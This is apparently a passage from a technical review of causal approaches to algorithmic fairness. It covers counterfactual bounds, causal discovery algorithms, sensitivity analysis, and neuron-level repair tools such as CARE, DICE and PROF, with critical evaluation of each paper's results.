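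These results assume no hidden confounders. In artificial data with a hidden confounder, the bounds were far less useful. In one group, the true effect was 0.15 and the bounds were −0.45 and 0.55. The bounds were exactly 1 apart in all four groups. Each group's actual approval rate is known, so a gap of 1 means its counterfactual approval rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The method also needs more computation as graphs grow. A binary variable with two binary causes can respond to them in 16 ways, and one with four causes can respond in 65,536. Wu and colleagues note that only the variables responsible for the ambiguity need to be handled this way.

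Wu, Zhang and Wu show that, without hidden confounders, the data leave the counterfactual undetermined exactly when the known facts about the person include a mediator. A lender almost always knows some mediators, such as an applicant's job or savings. The earlier equation for years worked avoids the problem only by assuming that U would be the same for either sex. Wu, Zhang and Wu also give simpler bounds, which use the network's lowest and highest approval rates over the values the mediator could take. In the permanent-jobs example, these bounds are 0% and 100%, much weaker than 40% to 100%.

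### How algorithms learn a graph

Analysts who do not know the graph often try to infer it from data. The *PC algorithm*, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, relies on tests of independence. Suppose that it receives records of sex, permanent jobs and home ownership. Men own homes more often, but among people with the same job status, men and women own homes equally often. PC works as follows:

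1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between two variables if they are independent, either overall or among people who are alike in some other respect. Here the link between sex and home ownership disappears, which leaves sex — job — home.
3. Look for variables with two separate causes. If sex and home ownership were separate causes of having a job, they would be unrelated overall and become related among people with the same job status. The data show the opposite, so PC rules this out.
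4. Add any further arrowheads that follow from the ones already found, and leave the other links without a direction.

Three graphs remain: sex → job → home, sex ← job ← home, and sex ← job → home. They imply the same independences, so no test of independence can distinguish them. PC therefore returns all three as an *equivalence class*, drawn as one graph with undirected links. If we know from outside the data that no other recorded feature can cause sex, only sex → job → home is possible, which fixes the direction of both links.

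PC assumes no hidden confounders, no selection bias and no feedback loops, and that the results of the independence tests are correct. It also assumes that no two effects cancel exactly. In the earlier example of an employer who adds one unit to the pay of the gender that performs one unit worse, gender and pay are unrelated overall, so PC would remove the link between them and miss the discrimination.

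*Greedy equivalence search* (GES) gives graphs a higher score for fitting the data well and a lower score for extra arrows. It starts with no arrows, repeatedly adds the one that improves the score most until no addition helps, and then removes arrows as long as that improves the score. Graphs in the same equivalence class get the same score, so GES also returns a class. It needs assumptions about confounders and selection similar to PC's, and its score must suit the kind of data.

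LiNGAM, the algorithm CausalFT uses to build its graphs, returns a single graph because it assumes that the equations are linear, that the noise terms are independent and not normally distributed, and that there are no hidden confounders. Suppose that a cause C is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its effect is E = C + N, where the noise N is independent of C and is also +1 or −1 with equal probability. If we predict E from C, the error is N, which is +1 or −1 whatever C is. If we predict C from E, the best linear prediction is E/2, and the error is 0 when E is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when E is 0. The error is independent of the predictor only when we predict the effect from the cause, so LiNGAM can identify which variable is the cause. If C and N were normally distributed, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and LiNGAM could not tell which direction was correct.

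Linear equations suit measurements better than categories such as marital status, whose numerical codes are arbitrary. LiNGAM is therefore a poor fit for a dataset like Adult, which has many such categories.

The stability under resampling that Du and Chen cite in favour of LiNGAM shows only that a graph depends little on which records were in the dataset. It cannot reveal an error that affects every sample. An algorithm that linked every pair of columns and pointed each arrow from the alphabetically earlier name to the later one would be perfectly stable, but it would always draw age as a cause of sex. Real algorithms can fail in the same way when a common cause is unrecorded. If family wealth leads to both permanent jobs and home ownership but is missing from the data, the association between the two appears in every resample, and more data make the false link more stable. Instability is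 more informative, because an arrow that keeps changing direction is clearly unreliable.

### Fairness advice under neighbouring graphs

Engineers have rules of thumb for training fair models, such as keeping as many features as possible. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested whether such practices survive small changes to the process that generated the data. Their search has five steps:

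1. Learn an equivalence class from a real dataset with PC, GES or a third algorithm called SIMY, and list the graphs in it.
2. Fit equations to each graph, and produce 1,000 versions of it with slightly different coefficients.
3. Generate artificial records from these versions, and reject any that are too far from the real records.
4. Train models on the accepted records with and without the practice, and compare their equal opportunity differences (ignoring the sign).
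5. Continue from the pair of versions that disagree most, until the practice does what the advice claims in one and not in the other, or until four hours have passed.

When the search found a contradiction, it usually took about five minutes. The experiments covered six datasets and tested logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines, but no neural networks.

For Adult, GES left two links undirected, which allowed up to four graphs. One of these links joined gender and occupation. Monjezi and colleagues consider both directions defensible, since gender may influence which occupation people choose, or occupation may shape how society perceives gender. The earlier dispute about whether sex can be a cause bears on this choice. When a graph-based test changes a woman's gender, it must also update her occupation if gender influences occupation, but not if the arrow points the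 other way.

Monjezi and colleagues then removed various features before training a logistic regression. When the arrow ran from gender to occupation, this usually increased unfairness, as earlier research had found. Removing working hours and marital status, for example, raised the equal opportunity difference by 0.15. When the arrow was reversed, every removal they tried reduced unfairness, by up to 0.13.

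They say their study covers eight practices, which seem to be the ones below. For four of them, the table gives the number of dataset-model combinations in which the equal opportunity difference changed by no more than 0.01 under either of the two versions that disagreed most.

| Practice | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the protected attribute | Little change in 5 of 18 combinations |
| Remove other features at random | Opposite effects under the two Adult graphs |
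| Keep a fixed number of the best features (SelectKBest) | Little change in 5 of 18 |
| Keep a fixed percentage of the best features (SelectPercentile) | Little change in 3 of 18 |
| Keep features with a statistically significant link to the outcome (SelectFpr) | Little change in 10 of 18 |
| Choose training settings that promote fairness | No setting had a consistent effect |
| Use different decision thresholds for different groups (Threshold Optimizer) | Robust in 5 of 15 |
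| Adjust predictions to balance error rates (Calibrated Equalized Odds) | Robust in 2 of 15 |

SelectFpr was the most robust practice, but none was robust in every case. Threshold Optimizer was robust for all three types of model on a dataset of student grades, but with logistic regression on a heart disease dataset, its effect on the equal opportunity difference ranged from 0.03 to 0.25 across graphs. The training settings that most affected fairness also changed from graph to graph. In the Adult dataset, none of the four most influential settings under one graph were among the top four under another.

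Monjezi and colleagues also simulated a change in how common the favourable outcome is, such as the share of people with high incomes. None of the four feature-removal methods they tested was robust to this change. In the heart disease data, SelectFpr raised the equal opportunity difference by 0.12 in one version, although the paper's introduction describes it as robust to such changes. Several figures in the text also disagree with the main table, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. For example, when gender is removed from Adult, the text reports a fall of 0.13 under one graph and a rise of 0.09 under another, while the table shows falls of 0.01 and 0.47 for logistic regression.

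The experiments are weaker evidence about the direction of arrows than they seem. With sufficiently flexible equations, two graphs in the same equivalence class can generate exactly the same data. The equal opportunity difference depends only on the data and the model, so if both Adult graphs had reproduced the census equally well, removing a feature would have had the same effect under both. The opposite effects must come from differences in how well the fitted equations match the data. The SelectFpr results support this reading, because in every case the two versions that disagreed most had identical arrows and differed only in their coefficients.

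The artificial records were also imperfect copies. For Adult, on average only 46% of the records from GES graphs passed the distance check. The same practices had smaller effects on the original datasets, where the three feature-selection methods produced changes of at most 0.05. Monjezi and colleagues conclude that testing on the original data alone makes the practices look too reliable. The search may instead exaggerate their fragility, since it looks for the largest disagreement among thousands of versions. Either way, the method is a useful stress test of fairness advice but weak evidence about what happens when an arrow in the causal graph is wrong.

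### Measuring sensitivity to a hidden confounder

The search over neighbouring graphs assumes that there are no hidden confounders. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, instead ask how unfair a predictor could be if there were one. Their main example predicts law students' first-year grades. In the assumed graph, race influences both earlier grades and admission test scores, and earlier grades influence test scores. The method has four steps:

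1. Fit the equations as if there were no confounder, and train a predictor on the *residuals*, the parts of each student's grades and scores that the equations do not explain. This predictor is counterfactually fair if the assumed model is right.
2. Choose a correlation p between the background factors for grades and test scores. This represents a hidden common cause, such as the quality of a student's school.
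3. Fit the equations again with that correlation, and use them to compute what each student's grades and scores would have been with a different race.
4. Give the predictor these counterfactual records, and average the squared change in its predictions:

unfairness = (1/n) · Σ (f(εᵢ) − f(εᵢ′))²

Here f is the predictor, and εᵢ and εᵢ′ are student i's actual and counterfactual residuals, both calculated with the original equations. The analyst cannot determine p from the data, so they repeat the calculation for many values of p. An expert then judges whether the value of p at which unfairness becomes unacceptable is plausible. With more than two features, the correlations can combine in many ways, and the method searches for the worst combination below a chosen limit.

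In the law school data, unfairness jumped as p moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose faster. Negative correlations raised unfairness less than positive ones. The pattern was similar in a second experiment, which predicted the health of staff in the UK's National Health Service from three measures of job satisfaction, with race as the protected attribute.

Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight misfit in the model caused the first jump and that numerical instability caused the last rise. If all the equations were linear, with no interactions, this measure would be zero for every p, for the same reason that the woman's counterfactual savings were $29,000 with or without the hidden effect of health. The increases must therefore come from the curved terms in the fitted equations, the penalty used in fitting them, or numerical error. The results may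 depend as much on the choice of equations as on confounding.

The paper also reports that counterfactually fair predictors remain fairer than ordinary ones, even with strong confounding. But it scores the fair predictor by comparing its predictions for actual and counterfactual records, and the ordinary ones by how far their predictions are from the fair predictor's. An ordinary predictor can differ from the fair one just because it is more accurate, so the comparison does not support the claim.

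### Requiring fairness under several models

If experts disagree about the causal model, an engineer could try to satisfy all of them, but exact fairness under several models is usually too strict a requirement. Suppose one expert thinks being a woman reduces a person's work experience by two years, and another thinks it reduces it by three. A counterfactually fair network must treat a woman with six years of experience like a man with eight to satisfy the first expert, and like a man with nine to satisfy the second. Men with eight and nine years must therefore get the same decision. The same argument applies to women with seven years, eight years and so on, so if everyone has worked a whole number of years, the network must give everyone the same decision.

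*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) therefore allows each person's score to differ from their counterfactual's score by up to a small amount, ε, under every candidate model. For example, the score 0.05 × (X + 2.5A) is a compromise between the two experts' models, and it differs from the counterfactual's score by only 0.025 under either one. If a model gives several possible counterfactuals for one person, a small proportion of them, δ, may exceed the limit.

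During training, they add a penalty to the usual prediction error:

λ · Σ max(0, |f(actual record) − f(counterfactual record)| − ε)

The sum covers every person, every alternative value of the protected attribute and every candidate model, and is averaged over people. A larger λ enforces fairness more strongly. The causal models are needed only during training, so the finished predictor takes an ordinary record as input. Russell and colleagues reject the simpler idea of averaging predictors that are each fair under a different model, because the average could be unfair under all of the models.

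They tested the method with two candidate models each for law school grades and COMPAS. The two COMPAS graphs differed in which arrows linked the defendant's records and risk score. The fairness limit had to hold for 95% of people under both models. On COMPAS, a neural network trained this way was much more accurate than giving everyone the same prediction, even with strict limits. Its accuracy approached that of an unrestricted network as ε grew.

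A limit on scores does not guarantee equal decisions, since a difference of 0.025 can still move someone across the approval threshold. A reviewer for NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, raised a more basic objection, asking where the list of candidate models comes from. The method offers no protection if the true model is missing from the list. It is most useful when a dispute has produced specific alternatives, such as different graphs from two expert witnesses.

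### Working with a partly known graph

An equivalence class provides a set of candidate graphs but not their equations. Zuo and colleagues use it to divide features into three groups. *Definite descendants* descend from the protected attribute in every graph in the class, *definite non-descendants* in none, and *possible descendants* in some but not all. Their algorithm sorts the features by examining paths in the partly directed graph, without listing every graph in the class.

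A predictor that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair whichever graph in the class is correct. Zuo and colleagues call this method Fair. A second method, FairRelax, adds the possible descendants to improve accuracy. In artificial datasets with ten variables, a predictor that used every feature had an average error of 0.62 and an unfairness score of 0.288. FairRelax had an error of 1.03 and a score of 0.023, and Fair had an error of 1.14 and a score of zero. These tests used the correct equivalence class, so they do not show how mistakes by PC or GES would affect the results.

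The problem becomes easier if nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute. Zuo and colleagues prove that there are then no possible descendants, as in the example of sex, jobs and homes, so engineers can choose the same features they would choose if they knew the whole graph. In Adult, this assumption would also orient the link between gender and occupation, with the arrow pointing to occupation. It cannot correct a link that the algorithm missed or wrongly added.

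On records of 395 students taking mathematics, GES with this assumption identified four descendants of sex: study time, going out with friends, and alcohol consumption on weekdays and at weekends. Leaving out sex and these features raised the error only from 3.49 to 3.51 and reduced the unfairness score from 0.76 to zero. But the counterfactual students came from the same learned graph, so the score had to be zero even if the graph was wrong.

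Excluding descendants lowers accuracy more when most of the useful features descend from the protected attribute. Wu, Zhang and Wu had already used their bounds to keep such features when the graph is known. They adjusted a classifier's decisions so that the largest possible effect of the protected attribute stayed within 0.05. On Adult, logistic regression was 69.5% accurate with this adjustment, 66.9% accurate with only non-descendants, and 77.2% accurate with no fairness requirement.

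*Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to equivalence classes. Its method, CF-ICG, learns only the part of the graph around the protected attribute and uses independence tests to sort the other features into Zuo and colleagues' three groups. It then calculates bounds for every combination of possible descendants among the known facts about a person, so three possible descendants give eight combinations. Finally, it adjusts the network's decisions so that the worst bound stays within a limit, normally 0.05.

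The table gives accuracy on three real datasets, with the unfairness score in brackets. The third dataset contains US census records, and the task is to predict whether people have public health insurance.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Public health insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 78.7% (0.193) | 68.3% (0.232) | 78.4% (0.247) |
| Fair | 70.4% (0.097) | 63.1% (0.188) | 71.9% (0.077) |
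| FairRelax | 71.2% (0.116) | 63.2% (0.203) | 72.3% (0.104) |
| CF-ICG | 75.3% (0.043) | 65.2% (0.048) | 74.8% (0.037) |

CF-ICG was more accurate and fairer than the two methods that select features. When Su and colleagues removed or reversed arrows in the causal graph on artificial data, its performance also fell less than that of the other methods tested, perhaps because it uses only a small part of the graph.

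The unfairness scores on real data are weaker evidence than they appear. Nobody knows the true graphs for these datasets, so Su and colleagues learned an equivalence class with PC, removed any arrows into the protected attribute, and picked one graph at random to treat as the true one. The scores therefore measure fairness on the assumption that PC found the right class. Fair uses only features that are not descendants of the protected attribute in any graph in the class, so its unfairness should be zero if the chosen graph comes from that class. Its score of 0.188 on COMPAS suggests that Fair used a different learned graph, or that the simulated counterfactuals did not follow the chosen one.

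Both approaches require a correct equivalence class rather than a complete graph. PC and GES reliably find that class only if there are no hidden confounders and no selection bias. Lending and criminal justice data often violate both conditions.

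## Finding and changing the neurons that cause unfair outputs

The causal models so far have described people, and analysts had to assume or estimate the equations. A trained neural network can also be written as a structural causal model, with neurons as its variables and equations that are known exactly. Several tools use such a model for *weight repair*, which means changing selected parameters of a trained network without retraining it.

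### A network as a causal model

In a feed-forward network, each layer of neurons passes its values only to later layers, so the connections form a causal graph without cycles, and the weights supply an equation for each neuron. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) states this as a formal proposition, in which background factors affect only the input neurons and everything after the input layer is deterministic.

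Suppose that a small lending network receives an applicant's sex (A = 1 for women) and years worked (X), and has two hidden neurons:

- H₁ ← max(0, X − 2A)
- H₂ ← max(0, X − 5)
- score ← 0.05·H₁ + 0.05·H₂

The network approves anyone who scores at least 0.6. A woman who has worked for nine years has H₁ = 7 and H₂ = 4, so she scores 0.55 and the network refuses her. A man who has worked for nine years scores 0.65, and the network approves him. The intervention do(H₁ = 8) replaces the first equation with H₁ ← 8. Both applicants then score 0.6, which closes the 0.1 gap. Fixing H₂ at any value leaves the gap unchanged. The whole direct effect of sex therefore passes through H₁.

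An engineer can intervene on a neuron by overwriting its value while the network runs, then compare the outputs for the same applicant with and without the change. Nobody can intervene on a person's sex this way, so an analyst has to estimate what a woman's career would have been if she had been a man, and the data may only narrow the answer to a range.

To model the network causally, the engineer must still make an assumption about the input data, because a neuron's average effect depends on which inputs the engineer averages over. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that input features do not cause one another, though they may share a hidden confounder. This assumption suits photographs, where changing one pixel leaves its neighbours unchanged, but not loan applications if sex affects how long people work.

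### How CARE repairs a network

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, introduced CARE, a tool that looks for the neurons responsible for a fault and adjusts their weights. For unfairness, it works as follows:

1. Compare the rates at which the network gives different groups the favourable prediction. If the largest gap is within a chosen limit, stop.
2. Fix one hidden neuron h at a value β. Run pairs of inputs that differ only in the protected attribute, and average the gap between their scores:

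   E[ |N(x) − N(x′)| given do(h = β) ]

   where N(x) and N(x′) are the network's scores for the two inputs.
3. Repeat this for every hidden neuron, rank the neurons by the result, and select the top 10%.
4. Search for better weights for the selected neurons.
5. Check the gap and the accuracy again. If accuracy has fallen by more than three percentage points, report a failure.

The search in step 4 uses *particle swarm optimisation*, which is loosely based on flocks of birds. Each of 20 "particles" is a full set of candidate weights for the selected neurons. In every round, a particle moves partly in its previous direction, partly towards the best weights it has found so far, and partly towards the best that any particle has found:

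v ← 0.8·v + r₁·(p − w) + r₂·(g − w)

w ← w + v

Here w is the particle's current weights, v is its velocity, p and g are the two best sets of weights, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. The best weights are those with the lowest value of

fitness = (1 − α)·UB + α·(1 − accuracy)

UB, short for "undesirable behaviour", is here the share of sampled inputs that are discriminatory instances under the attribute-only test. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of accuracy. The search ends when the gap is within the limit, when ten rounds in a row bring no improvement, or after 100 rounds. According to the paper, every particle starts at the original weights with zero velocity. Under these equations they would never move, so the software must add some variation.

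The paper's running example is a network with 139 neurons, trained on Adult. The network's gap between men and women was 1.30%, above the limit of 1%, which Sun and colleagues say is probably too strict for real use. CARE took two minutes to rank the neurons and selected 13 of them. With α = 0.8, the search ended after 17 rounds. The gap fell to 0.70%, and accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.86.

The table gives the results for all six fairness repairs.

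| Dataset | Protected attribute | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Race | 4.31% | 1.19% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Adult | Age | 3.31% | 2.30% | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Adult | Sex | 1.30% | 0.70% | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| German Credit | Age | 6.59% | 0.05% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German Credit | Sex | 5.24% | 3.74% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bank Marketing | Age | 5.44% | 0.28% | 0.92 | 0.91 |

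On average, CARE reduced the gap by 61.9% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. An earlier method, which approximates the network with a simpler probabilistic model and adjusts the most sensitive neurons, reduced the gap by 45.1% and lowered accuracy by 2.2%. However, three of the six gaps (race and age in Adult, and sex in German Credit) were still above the 1% limit after CARE's repair.

The perfect accuracy on German Credit is also suspicious, since other researchers' networks get about 73% on this dataset. The network had probably memorised the records used to measure its accuracy. If so, the unchanged accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would perform on new applicants.

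The gaps are also small because Sun and colleagues measured them on invented people whose features they drew independently of one another. In the real Adult data, the rates of high income for men and women differ by about 20 percentage points, and an accurate network would normally reproduce much of that difference. Drawing the features independently removes the part that comes through occupation, working hours and marital status, so CARE's figure of 1.30% measures little more than the average direct effect of sex.

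### Does CARE select the right neurons?

The formula in step 2 seems to rank the neurons in the wrong order. It scores each neuron by the gap that remains when that neuron is held constant. In the small lending network, the score is 0 for H₁, which carries the effect of sex, and 0.1 for H₂, which does not, so CARE would select H₂. Subtracting each score from the original gap would correct this, giving 0.1 for H₁ and 0 for H₂. The paper does not specify how CARE chooses β or combines the results for different values of β, so the software may do something similar.

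Sun and colleagues tested the ranking by running the same search on neurons chosen in other ways. These are the averages over the six fairness repairs, calculated from their detailed results:

| Neurons whose weights the search could change | Reduction in the gap | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| CARE's selection | 61.9% | 1.5 |
| The same number, selected by gradient | 73.6% | 17.8 |
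| The same number, selected at random | 73.7% | 11.8 |
| All neurons | 67.8% | 20.1 |

Changing random neurons improved fairness more than changing the ones CARE selected, so the argument for the causal ranking depends on accuracy. But the accuracy losses are hard to reconcile with the fitness formula. For sex in Adult, where α was 0.8, the search with random neurons lost 11.2 points of accuracy. This raises the fitness value, which the search minimizes, by 0.8 × 0.112 = 0.09. Since UB has a weight of only 0.2, it would have to fall by 0.45 to compensate. A search that starts from the original weights and keeps the best result should accept such a loss only if at least 45% of the sampled inputs were originally discriminatory instances. The paper does not report the share, but Galhotra and colleagues found only 11% for sex in the decision tree they tested on Adult, so the alternative searches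 may have worked badly.

The evidence for the ranking is better when CARE is used to remove *backdoors*. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data, so that a small mark on an image makes the network choose the attacker's category. CARE reduced the success rate of such attacks by 99.5% on average, compared with 27% for gradient selection and 6% for random selection. For backdoors, the formula averages the score for the attacker's category instead of a gap between two scores, so a high value does suggest that the neuron contributes to the fault.

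Sun and colleagues also argue that gradients reflect statistical correlation, whereas CARE measures causes. This description of gradients is unfair because, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain, a gradient is the effect of a very small intervention on one input. However, it applies only near the input's current value, and can be zero where a larger change would matter. *FairFLRep* (2025), a more recent repair method, does not use a causal model. It scores individual weights, usually in the last layer, by combining the gradient of the network's error with each weight's contribution to the decision.

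### DICE and bits of protected information

The attribute-only test gives a yes or no answer for each person. Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to rank cases by severity. Their tool, DICE, gives the network every combination of a person's protected attributes, keeps the other features fixed, and puts similar scores into the same group. In the experiments, two scores more than 0.025 apart could not share a group. If there are k groups, the amount of protected information in the result is

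Q = log₂ k

in bits. This version uses *min-entropy*. The version based on *Shannon entropy* also takes account of the sizes of the groups:

Q = log₂ m − Σ (nᵢ/m) · log₂ nᵢ

where m is the number of combinations and nᵢ is the number in group i. The paper's example has 16 combinations of sex, race and age:

| Sizes of the score groups | Min-entropy version | Shannon version |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
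| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2.3 bits | 1.9 bits |
| Sixteen groups of 1 | 4 bits | 4 bits |

DICE uses the min-entropy version to guide its search for severe cases. After an hour on the Adult dataset, the search reached 4.05 bits out of a possible 5.3. In 15 minutes on the same dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, DICE found 79,000 discriminatory instances, compared with 21,600 for NeuronFair and 18,200 for ADF.

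Bits are a doubtful measure of severity, though. If the versions of one person score 0.60, 0.63, 0.66, 0.69 and 0.72, they form five groups, or 2.3 bits, but a bank with a threshold of 0.5 would approve all of them. Someone who scores 0.1 as a woman and 0.9 as a man has only two groups, or 1 bit, but the bank's decision would depend on their sex. DICE considers the distance between groups only to break ties.

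To find the source of the unfairness, DICE first measures how far each layer's values move when the protected attributes change, and picks the layer with the largest relative increase over all earlier ones. This was the second layer in seven of the ten networks tested. DICE then forces each neuron in that layer to be active and then inactive, and compares the average number of score groups in the two cases. It considers only values that keep accuracy within 0.05 of the original.

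DICE does not need to adjust for common causes because it sets the neuron's value directly, which cuts the neuron off from those causes. Monjezi and colleagues say the feed-forward structure makes the adjustment unnecessary, but the structure alone is not enough, since neurons in the same layer share causes in earlier layers.

They also suggest that a fault in the input layer indicates bias in the training data, while a fault in a deeper layer indicates a problem with training. But every layer's weights come from the same data, so the network could store a biased pattern from that data in any layer.

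The simplest repair is to keep one neuron permanently on or off. The table shows whichever setting reduced the number of score groups more.

| Dataset | Average score groups before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 22.7 | 18.2 | 0.882 | 0.850 |
| COMPAS | 5.2 | 2.7 | 0.976 | 0.971 |
| German Credit | 5.1 | 3.5 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Credit default | 8.1 | 6.7 | 0.827 | 0.822 |
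| Heart disease | 6.9 | 6.6 | 0.960 | 0.916 |
| Bank Marketing | 6.0 | 3.2 | 0.923 | 0.893 |
| Diabetes | 3.9 | 2.9 | 0.993 | 0.956 |
| Student grades | 6.4 | 2.3 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| US medical survey, 2015 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 0.898 | 0.866 |
| US medical survey, 2016 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 0.913 | 0.903 |

The reduction in the number of groups ranges from 64% for student grades to 5% for heart disease, where the repair lowered accuracy by more than four points. Measured in bits, the 20% reduction for Adult is only about 7%, from roughly 4.5 to 4.2. The experiments did not include a comparison with randomly chosen neurons, so they show that some single neurons matter, but not how much the causal search helps to find them.

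### Counterfactual repair

*Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (Vares and Johnson, 2025) describes a related method by Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), Counterfactual Causality-Based Repair (CCBR). CCBR treats the network as a counterfactual causal model and traces faults to particular neurons. It then adjusts those neurons with NSGA-III, an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several goals, which can produce a range of compromises between fairness and accuracy. CARE, by contrast, needs someone to choose α in advance. Vares and Johnson say that CCBR requires heavy computation and lowers accuracy in some cases, and that it is uncertain whether it works on larger networks.

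### Repairs with a guarantee

Neither CARE nor DICE guarantees that a repaired network is fair, even for the inputs used in the repair. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, address this with a method called PROF. It starts from a set of 100 training records. For each one, it considers every version of the person with different protected attributes, and calculates a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. PROF then makes two changes:

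1. It trains the earlier layers to narrow these ranges, while also training on a small set of ordinary records to preserve accuracy.
2. It finds the smallest change to the last layer's weights that puts each person's whole range of scores on one side of the decision threshold.

The small lending network illustrates the second step. For an applicant who has worked for nine years, H₁ lies between 7 and 9 depending on sex, and H₂ is 4. The score therefore lies between 0.55 and 0.65, on both sides of the 0.6 threshold. The smallest change that fixes this lowers the weight on H₁ from 0.05 to just under 0.0444, which brings the highest score just below 0.6. The network now refuses both the man and the woman, which is consistent with PROF's guarantee because PROF only ensures that their decisions match.

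Simple ranges can be too wide because they treat neurons as independent and so include combinations of values that no input could produce. PROF therefore also records how each neuron's limits depend on the inputs, which allows smaller changes to the weights.

Ma and colleagues compared PROF with CARE and two methods that train the network further, flipping and GRFT. Flipping trains on records with the protected attribute changed and the outcome kept the same. GRFT trains the network to give similar outputs for similar people. The table gives the average share of discriminatory instances under the attribute-only test, across nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

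| Method | The 100 repair records | Full dataset | Random inputs | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 9.2% | 10.1% | 4.8% | |
| Flipping | 3.6% | 4.1% | 1.9% | −1.8 |
| CARE | 3.3% | 4.5% | 3.5% | −2.4 |
| GRFT | 2.8% | 3.0% | 1.3% | −3.3 |
| PROF | 0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | −2.3 |

CARE removed more than half of the discriminatory instances in the full datasets, but only 27% of those among random inputs. When it repaired the COMPAS network for sex discrimination, the share of discriminatory instances in the full dataset rose instead, from 1.8% to 3.2%. When it repaired the COMPAS network for age discrimination, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 65.4%, and 17 of the 100 repair records were still discriminatory instances. CARE was also slower than PROF, averaging 244 seconds compared with 18.

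Ma and colleagues also ran four test generators on the networks before and after repair. Over the nine combinations, the number of discriminatory instances fell by an average of 22% to 43% after CARE's repairs and 84% to 97% after PROF's, depending on the generator. For age in Bank Marketing, EIDIG found 52% more instances after CARE's repair than before. The main exception to PROF's advantage was sex in Adult, where CARE did better on three of the four generators.

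The paper does not report the value of α it used for CARE, so a different value might have given fairer but less accurate networks. Still, PROF does not select the neurons that cause unfair outputs, and flipping, which is far simpler than CARE, did better on random inputs. This weakens the argument that a repair has to begin by locating those neurons.

PROF's guarantee covers only the 100 repair records and the versions of them with other protected attributes. The low figures for the full datasets and random inputs were measured, not proven. PROF can also cover small differences in one other feature, such as an hour more or less of work per week, and it still reduced discriminatory instances outside the repair set by over 90% on average.

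### The missing model of the world

CARE, DICE and PROF compare inputs that differ only in protected attributes. None uses a causal graph of the applicants, and each can miss indirect discrimination or create it.

If being a woman reduces years worked by three, as in the earlier equation, then the male counterfactual of the woman with nine years of work has worked for 12 years. He scores 0.95, so the gap under the graph-based test is 0.40 instead of 0.10. Fixing H₁ now leaves a gap of 0.15, because H₂ responds to the extra years. A search that uses attribute-only pairs cannot detect H₂'s contribution.

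Repair can also undo a correction. Network 2 from the earlier example adds three years to women's work experience and is counterfactually fair, but it fails the attribute-only test. A successful attribute-only repair could turn it into Network 1, which does not use sex and fails the graph-based test, and the repair tool would report this change as an improvement.

Combining the two causal models would be simple in principle. An engineer could replace the second input in each of CARE's pairs with the person's counterfactual, calculated from a model of the world, and then intervene on the neurons as before. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) takes a step in this direction by allowing input features to influence one another and splitting a feature's total effect on the output into a direct part and a part that passes through other features. In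 the combined method, the interventions on neurons would still be exact, but the choice of which neurons to change would depend on an uncertain model of the applicants.

The two models are easy to confuse. Vares and Johnson list CARE's paper twice, once as a neuron-level method and once as a feature-level method that removes "biases in input data relationships". The second description does not fit, because CARE assumes that the inputs have no causal relationships with one another.

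They identify five gaps in research on causal repair:

- **Computing cost.** They warn that causal models become impractical for large networks. CARE's ranking step grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, but the networks in its fairness experiments had fewer than 150.
- **Learning causal graphs from complex data.** This is a problem for models of the world. A network's own graph is already known.
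- **Competing goals.** Repairs have to balance fairness, robustness and accuracy, and Vares and Johnson recommend algorithms that handle several goals at once, like the one in CCBR.
- **No standard benchmarks.** CARE reports gaps between groups, DICE counts score groups, and PROF counts discriminatory instances, so their percentages are not comparable.
- **Poor fit with existing software.** Vares and Johnson propose ready-made network layers that support causal analysis.

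The lack of benchmarks is the most urgent of these problems for fairness. A useful benchmark would include artificial applicants whose data come from known equations, so that researchers could check a repaired network with the graph-based test as well as the attribute-only test.

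## Repair by retraining

Weight repair begins with the neurons or weights that seem responsible for unfair outputs. Retraining begins with the discriminatory instances themselves. Engineers usually follow four steps:

1. Run a test generator on the trained network and collect pairs of inputs that differ only in the protected attribute but get different decisions.
2. Give both inputs in each pair the same label.
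3. Add the pairs to the training data and train the network again.
4. Run a generator on the new network and count the fresh discriminatory instances. The old ones are a poor test because the network may have memorised them.

### Choosing the label

The small lending network from the previous section requires a score of 0.6 for approval. It gives a score of 0.65 to a man who has worked for nine years and 0.55 to a similar woman. If an engineer labels both records "approve", training raises the woman's score, and if the engineer labels both "refuse", it lowers the man's. Either label can remove the discriminatory instance, so the attribute-only test gives no reason to prefer one. But labelling thousands of pairs the same way can shift the approval rate for everyone.

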